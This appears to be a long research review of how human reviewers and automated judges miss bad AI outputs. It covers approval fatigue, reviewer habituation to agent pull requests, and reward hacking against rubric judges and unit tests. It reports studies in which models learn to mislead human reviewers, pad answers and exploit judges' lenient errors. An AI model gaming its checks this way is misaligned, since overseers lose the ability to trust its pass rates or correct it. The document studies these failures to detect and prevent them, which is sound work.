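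One explanation for why people miss rare problems is that they want stronger evidence before reporting them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in criterion in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A reviewer could therefore pass a suspicious line either because they saw it and decided not to report it, or because their mind had wandered and they never noticed it.

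Suppose the company's reviewers behave like Wolfe's searchers and also pass every good answer. With 500 bad answers in 1,000, they pass 35 of the bad ones, and the pass rate is 53.5%. If the assistant improves until only 10 answers are bad, they pass 3 of those, and the pass rate is 99.3%. Nearly all of that rise is real, and users receive far fewer bad answers. But each remaining bad answer is about four times as likely to get through, which matters especially if the rare failures are the serious ones. And if quality later falls, the reviewers may keep the habits they formed when bad answers were rare.

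These miss rates may not hold for code review, because reading code is not much like looking for a shape in a picture. Anthropic's test fits the pattern, since dangerous commands were rare for its testers, but it can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of fatigue or trust.

### What a high approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, which it calls approval fatigue. The rate could also be this high because nearly all the requests are for harmless actions.

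When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate can barely distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and reviewers approve all the safe ones, reviewers who catch every dangerous request will approve 99.0% of all requests, while those who catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some things. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, and the difference in rejection rates doesn't show how many commands users should have rejected.

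The change over time is just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93% for permission requests. If Anthropic counted both in the same way, the rejection rate has more than halved. The agent may be proposing fewer bad commands, or its users may be paying less attention. The mix of requests may also have changed, because by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and those commands no longer count.

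The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and give it more autonomy as they gain experience. This may reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work.

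An approval rate is much more informative when someone knows independently which actions deserved approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task under this design, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

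### Reviews of AI-written code

The most detailed field data on drift in individual reviewers comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which someone normally reviews before merging. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

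Between the first tenth of the reviews and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation explains this best. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This pattern doesn't rule out an improvement in the code, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents were updated during the study period, and the study did not directly measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*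 (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, found that the comments people did write were no less varied, specific or actionable than before.

Other studies disagree about whether human review is weakening. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. They also found that defensible choices in the analysis can reverse a result. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

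Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% had a human reviewer. Much of this lack of review seems to reflect which projects use agents. In projects with both agent and human-written pull requests, people helped review about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of their comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on the human-written ones.

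Measures of reviewers' attention also conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code, on both AI-written and other pull requests. The share of those other pull requests that received a human review had stayed at about 80%, so reviewers may become less attentive even when the share of pull requests they review holds steady. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

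The field evidence that reviewers have become easier to satisfy is thin, even though approval rates for some of them have clearly risen. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, which could mean that the agents' code was worse or that reviewers were stricter with it. These rates also don't measure whether the approved code was correct.

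### Re-marking old exam scripts

Exam organisations have long dealt with shifts in markers' standards, which they call rater drift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes rater drift as changes in how markers interpret and use the scoring criteria. If a test reuses a question and this year's markers are more generous than last year's, students will seem to have improved.

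To check for this, the organisation has this year's markers rescore some of last year's scripts, as Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. Suppose the same scripts averaged 3.2 points last year and 3.5 now. As with a model judge's anchor set, the extra 0.3 points must come from the marking, and a similar rise on new scripts would not be evidence that students had improved.

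The choice of scripts affects the result. Donoghue and colleagues show that two common statistics, the rate of exact agreement and the t-statistic for a difference in average scores, can mislead unless the analyst reweights the results. Selecting scripts by their original marks can cause errors because those with top marks include some whose first marker was generous. A second marker will tend to score those lower even if standards have not changed. In the same way, engineers who reread only answers they once passed will probably fail a few, and the company could wrongly conclude that the engineers have become stricter.

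Among trained markers, drift can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in 2019, in which mathematics marking stayed fairly stable and marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' results by less than one point on scales between 432 and 582 points wide.

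That is reassuring about exams, but exam markers have written criteria, and testing programmes use calibration exercises to keep their marking consistent. Someone approving an agent's commands in the middle of other work usually has neither.

### An experiment in persuasive errors

The drift described so far all happens in the reviewer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could instead produce outputs that fool reviewers who stay just as careful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human judgments, then trains the generator to get high scores from it. The generators in this study were two models with 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards.

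One task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgments of arguments for this kind of question. The other task was to write a program, and the reward was for passing the problem's two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that human reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

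Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, with 3 minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each, and could run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. They earned bonuses for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong verdicts | False-pass rate |
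|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-pass rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a reviewer wrote.

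Later work has cast doubt on how the training produced this effect. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. The generator therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

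The three researchers repeated the training for the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking was also absent when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, so the original result seems fragile. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

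Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that shortened inputs are common in training software. They said they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text.

The criticism is more about how the model was trained than about how the reviewers were measured, and the reviewers did have the passages in front of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change in outputs can raise people's false-pass rate by 18 to 24 points, though only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually does this. The critics accept that models in products trained on user feedback have learned to mislead people.

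*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### When the judge and its reviewers move together

Many companies tune a model judge until it agrees with their reviewers. If the reviewers can see the judge's scores while they work, the judge also influences the labels used to tune it. The reviewers and the judge can then both become more lenient while their agreement stays high.

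Suppose the judge and the reviewers both pass the same 10 of every 100 bad answers. An update makes the judge pass 30. The reviewers see its verdicts and give way on half of the extra passes, so they now pass 20. The company notices the disagreement and retunes the judge to match its reviewers. A second update of the same size repeats the process:

| Bad answers passed, out of 100 | Judge | Reviewers |
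|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| After the first update | 30 | 20 |
| After retuning | 20 | 20 |
| After the second update | 40 | 30 |
| After retuning | 30 | 30 |

The false-pass rate has tripled, yet the judge and the reviewers agree as well as they did at the start. Each retuning looks like a correction because it makes the judge stricter than it was just after the update. Anchors labeled before the first update would still show the change, unless these reviewers relabel them. Reviewers who label without seeing the judge's scores would not become more lenient along with the judge.

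Human code reviewers often work alongside an AI reviewer, which may influence their judgment. In the data from Duma and colleagues, an AI reviewer took part in about three-quarters of the agent pull requests that had a human reviewer, although the counts don't show who commented first. Yu, Liu and Zhang cite work by Jakesch and colleagues in which extended interaction with opinionated language models shifted people's judgments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. If reviewers influenced in this way provide the labels used to check an AI judge, their labels could closely match the judge's on minor problems while both miss the same serious ones.

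## When training adapts a model to an unchanged judge

When the coding company trains its assistant on the judge's verdicts, the pass rate can rise because the assistant adapts to the judge, while the anchors stay steady. Whether true quality rises too depends on the judge's errors and on how often the assistant already makes the mistakes that the judge misses.

### How an occasional error becomes a habit

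Training rewards false passes as much as good answers, so a few accidental ones in one round can lead to more in the next.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this cycle lowers true quality while the pass rate rises. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automated checks. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the checker passes every good answer, so its only errors are false passes.

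Let h be the share of passes that are false. True quality is then p(1 − h), and it falls whenever

p × (growth of h) > (1 − h) × (growth of p)

The right-hand side is the good answers that training adds by raising the pass rate, and the left-hand side is the good answers it loses as false passes make up a larger share of passes. If the assistant starts with 600 good answers and 40 false passes in 1,000, the pass rate is 64% and h is about 6%. If training changes those counts to 560 and 240, the pass rate rises to 80% and h to 30%. The higher pass rate alone would add 15 percentage points of good answers, but the rise in h removes 19, so true quality falls by four points.

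Moya and colleagues also derive what makes h grow. For each group of answers, they take the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to raise that group's probability fastest. Call these directions G for good answers, F for false passes and R for rejected answers. The log-odds of h, log(h/(1 − h)), then change at a rate of

p(1 − p) × [(F − G)·(G − R) + h × |F − G|²]

The second term in the brackets, called hack bias, is never negative. False passes contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so this term tends to grow with h. The first term, leakage, is positive when the adjustments that favour good answers over rejected ones also favour false passes over good ones. In the coding example, good answers might be tidier than rejected ones, and false passes tidier still, so any training towards tidiness would favour false passes most. If false passes look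 more like the rejected answers, leakage is negative, and learning to write good answers can make false passes less common.

The outcome therefore depends on the share of passes that are false when training starts. In a small simulation, true quality and the pass rate rose together when that share was 10%. At 30%, true quality rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker passed 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers deliberately made this an extreme case by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included as many false passes as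 correct answers.

No one could have detected the failure from the training records alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers, verdicts and parameters would be identical if every passed answer were correct, so an alarm that uses only these records would go off just as often when nothing was wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information about correctness from outside the records. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the passed answers and trained the model away from the false passes they found, 95.2% of its answers were correct. Auditing every passed answer raised this only to 97.2%. These audits always gave the right label, which human reviewers would not.

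### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

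The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they change. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed two curves:

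Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 8 answers gives a gold score of 0.80. The gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

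Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from its starting point. Penalising this divergence worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

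The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits well for methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as the truth.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

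√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond the point where K matches log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a decline. More data moves that point only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would double log M and raise the limit on the gain by about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. A developer who wants to optimise much harder against the same kind of judge therefore can't rely on a larger training set to make that safe.

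### A weak judge and a strong one

Developers who train models on open-ended questions now often use a language model to judge answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

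A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were more often lenient than strict. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

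To separate learning from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what was new. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. A small example with four criteria:

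| Criterion | w | N | J | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | New credit, and the panel accepts it |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | New credit, and all three reject it |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | New credit, but only two of the three reject it |
| D | 4 | 0 | 1 | All three reject it, but the credit is old |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, of which B accounts for 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. This is a cautious estimate because the panel must be unanimous.

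With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit the model earned was for work that did not meet the criteria. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical training against the weak judge with larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

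Because the rate is a share of new credits, it can rise when genuine gains dry up as well as when false ones multiply. An outside test helps here. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
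| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the scores the weak judge gave it kept rising. The model still finished well above where it started, so training against the weak judge improved it overall, but the training continued too long.

The panel members matched human experts' grades only somewhat better than the weak judge did. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong judge did about as well, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A company that compared the two judges on fixed answers would have seen a gap of four to six points, and could reasonably have chosen the much cheaper one. The difference became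 large only when a model trained against them. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so the exact figures might vary, but the contrast appeared in both fields.

They also had language models classify 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them.
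- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model produced more and more of the answers that cause a judge's ordinary mistakes, rather than discovering an unusual flaw.

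### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that uses only the model in training. They give the model a question and its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate each answer's log-probability under the model with the rubric in the prompt and without it, and subtract the first from the second. If the average per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means that the answers the model writes from the question alone have become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

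In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, and then stalled or reversed. Someone watching only the weak judges' scores would have had no reason to stop training early.

The method works because the model already does well when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it did not. Training against the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Answers written with the rubric are therefore a high and fairly stable target.

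This does not conflict with the proof by Moya and colleagues. The gap uses the rubric's text, and it depends on the model satisfying the criteria properly when it can see them. A model that met them only superficially would provide a poor target. The gap also can't detect a decline in anything the rubric doesn't cover.

### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the three-model panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

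The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had gained and lost:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, answers came to satisfy more of the first kind (from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the second (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Answers also almost tripled in length, and some of the extra claims they made were wrong.

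Rubrics can easily end up like this because the facts a good answer should contain fit in a list, but an answer can be misleading, padded or subtly false in too many ways to write down. A judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will still pass answers that a careful reader would reject. In terms of the pass-rate identity, the judge's specificity is high when measured against the rubric but low when measured against the standard the developer cares about.

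The strong judge reduced the damage. In one comparison, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. No human experts took part in this comparison, and the panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long answers that contained several. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes the style that training had produced. The researchers also did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics put 76% of their weight on included content, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The same model's HealthBench scores had risen, so a second rubric can help reveal a judge's errors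 and still have the same omissions as the first.

### Seven flawed checkers and an exact answer key

In all these experiments, another model supplies the ground truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a computer can calculate it exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of features sufficient for each decision. The model in training has to explain a decision, and the true reward depends on whether the explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the others.

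The researchers made seven damaged versions of the exact checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every answer in the background. All the runs started from a true reward of 0.731. Where the last column shows two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Checker used for training | Selection error | Scores on average | True reward after training |
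|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: are the cited features enough? | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: are the needed features there? | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: is the decision right? | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Out-of-date rules | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
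| Coarse categories of features | 0.036 | Slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The runs fall into four patterns. In the first, training against the sufficiency and recall-only checkers taught the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Citing all ten features is always enough, and neither checker deducts points for irrelevant ones. In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score on held-out cases ended at 0.940, while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The number of features per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but the explanations got slightly shorter. A monitor for growing length would therefore have missed the padding, though it would have caught the medical model.

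The model learned nothing from the outcome-only checker in 137 of the 150 training steps. In those steps, every answer in a group had the right decision, so every answer received the same reward. Group-based training gives answers an advantage of zero when their rewards are identical. The pass rate was 100% for most of training, while the quality of the model's explanations stayed about the same.

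Random errors in the checker weakened the training signal. With errors on 5% of features, the true reward still reached 0.821, but with errors on 15% or 30%, it ended below its starting point. The noisy checker's scores fell even faster, making the model look worse than it was.

The other three checkers did little or no harm. The checker with out-of-date rules scored answers far too low but still tended to rank better answers above worse ones, and group-based training depends mostly on the ranking. The coarse checker's second run ended slightly outside the range the researchers had set in advance as harmless. The language-model judge matched the exact checker's results, though only in a single run.

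Arunkumar and colleagues could anticipate much of this by auditing each checker on prepared explanations, some accurate, some padded and some wrong. Selection error is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. If a checker prefers the worse one in 1 pair out of 10 and ties in 2, its selection error is 0.2, and a coin flip would score 0.5. The audit also shows whether the checker is optimistic, scoring above the truth on average, or pessimistic, scoring below it. In the original experiments, the loss of true reward compared with exact training was roughly

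damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with something to learn

with β at 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. An optimistic checker does more harm per unit of selection error, probably because it pays the model for something easy to produce, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds rewards that good answers deserved.

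The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs, and its numbers did not replicate in a second implementation with different software, hardware and models. The sufficiency checker did some damage in all 10 new comparisons, and in 7 of them by more than two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Matching the size of the trained component, changing the numerical precision and training for longer did not explain the difference. Starting from a more competent model turned one negligible effect of 0.017 into a clear one of 0.087. Optimistic checkers again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit can therefore help people choose between checkers and spot a dangerous one, but it can't forecast how much quality a training run will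 lose.

### Which errors a model exploits first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, but a model can only learn to exploit the ones its answers happen to trigger during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a weakness's exposure as how often the model produces the relevant pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly passes it. If a model writes 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and passes 40% of the time earns about 4.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is much better at catching it.

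The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as empty symbols and bare claims of correctness. The model exploited at least one kind in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure, measured in rewards per step, in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6. The model never exploited a kind whose exposure started below about 1.9 rewards per step, and it exploited kinds with higher exposure sooner.

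Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be riskier. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, yet it led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems. A related judge with 93.3% accuracy led to exploitation in only one run, because it passed the worthless answers less often. Accuracy on a sample of ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will grade answers that the model hardly ever writes before training.

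Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When fewer answers in a group pass, each passing answer gets a larger advantage. In the earlier group-training example, three passes out of eight gave each passing answer an advantage of about 1.29. One pass would give about 2.65, and six would give about 0.58. On hard problems, a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to get any reward. In these runs, such an answer had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. A company that trains its assistant on harder tasks as it improves could therefore lead it to exploit a judge that had caused no problems before.

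The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. The original model wrote worthless answers of these kinds in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, and without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the data used to prepare the model. Six other runs used only 3% to 3.8%, and in each, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit weaknesses that nobody thought to plant examples of.

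Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in the judge. They added a fixed bonus to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a warm tone or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus as a measure of real quality. They tested each of the four features on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478.

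When exploitation began depended on how often the feature accompanied good work early in training. Where successful answers had the feature about as often as unsuccessful ones, exploitation began by step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and its exploitation began only after step 450. Ordinary learning makes a feature that accompanies good answers more common before the model has any separate reason to use it. Six cases are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but it fits Moya and colleagues' account of leakage. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the two settings without exploitation.

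How fast exploitation then spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features, and exploitation of the format bonus spread far more slowly. Changing the size of the bonus barely changed that speed.

After exploiting one weakness in a judge, a model may move on to another. In several of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern later overtook the first because the judge passed it more often. Once most answers use the first pattern, another becomes more common only if it passes more reliably. The researchers also tried blocking single patterns with a fixed rule, as a developer might after noticing a problem. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-pass rate, which the model had not exploited, and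 the model exploited the same pattern as before. In two others they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited, and it moved on to another, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

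## When test suites accept wrong code

Many companies that train coding models use unit tests as the checker, because confident comments and a tidy layout don't affect whether a program passes. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

Suppose the coding company wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its tests use the lists (3, 1, 2), (5, 9) and (7). The assistant writes a function that sets the maximum to zero, then goes through the list and updates the maximum whenever a number is larger. The function passes all three tests, but for the list (−4, −2) it returns 0 instead of −2. It will pass every time the company runs these tests, and so will any other function with the same mistake.

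*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the tests that developers write for their own projects. Some never run part of the code that a change affects, and others run it but check only superficial behaviour. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pandas, a Python data library, in which a model's change passed every original test but ignored an option called "into".

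### Why repeated errors do not average out

If one in ten of the assistant's wrong programs for the largest-number task has the start-at-zero mistake, and the tests catch all the others, the false-pass rate is 10%. A judge that passes each wrong program at random one time in ten has the same false-pass rate, but any particular wrong program then receives an average reward of 0.1 over many attempts, far less than a correct one. With the tests, the start-at-zero program receives a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct program, so the rewards never distinguish the two, however many attempts training includes.

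Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with probability p, so that passes became fails and fails became passes. A reversal turns each answer's advantage, A, into −A, so the average advantage is

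(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

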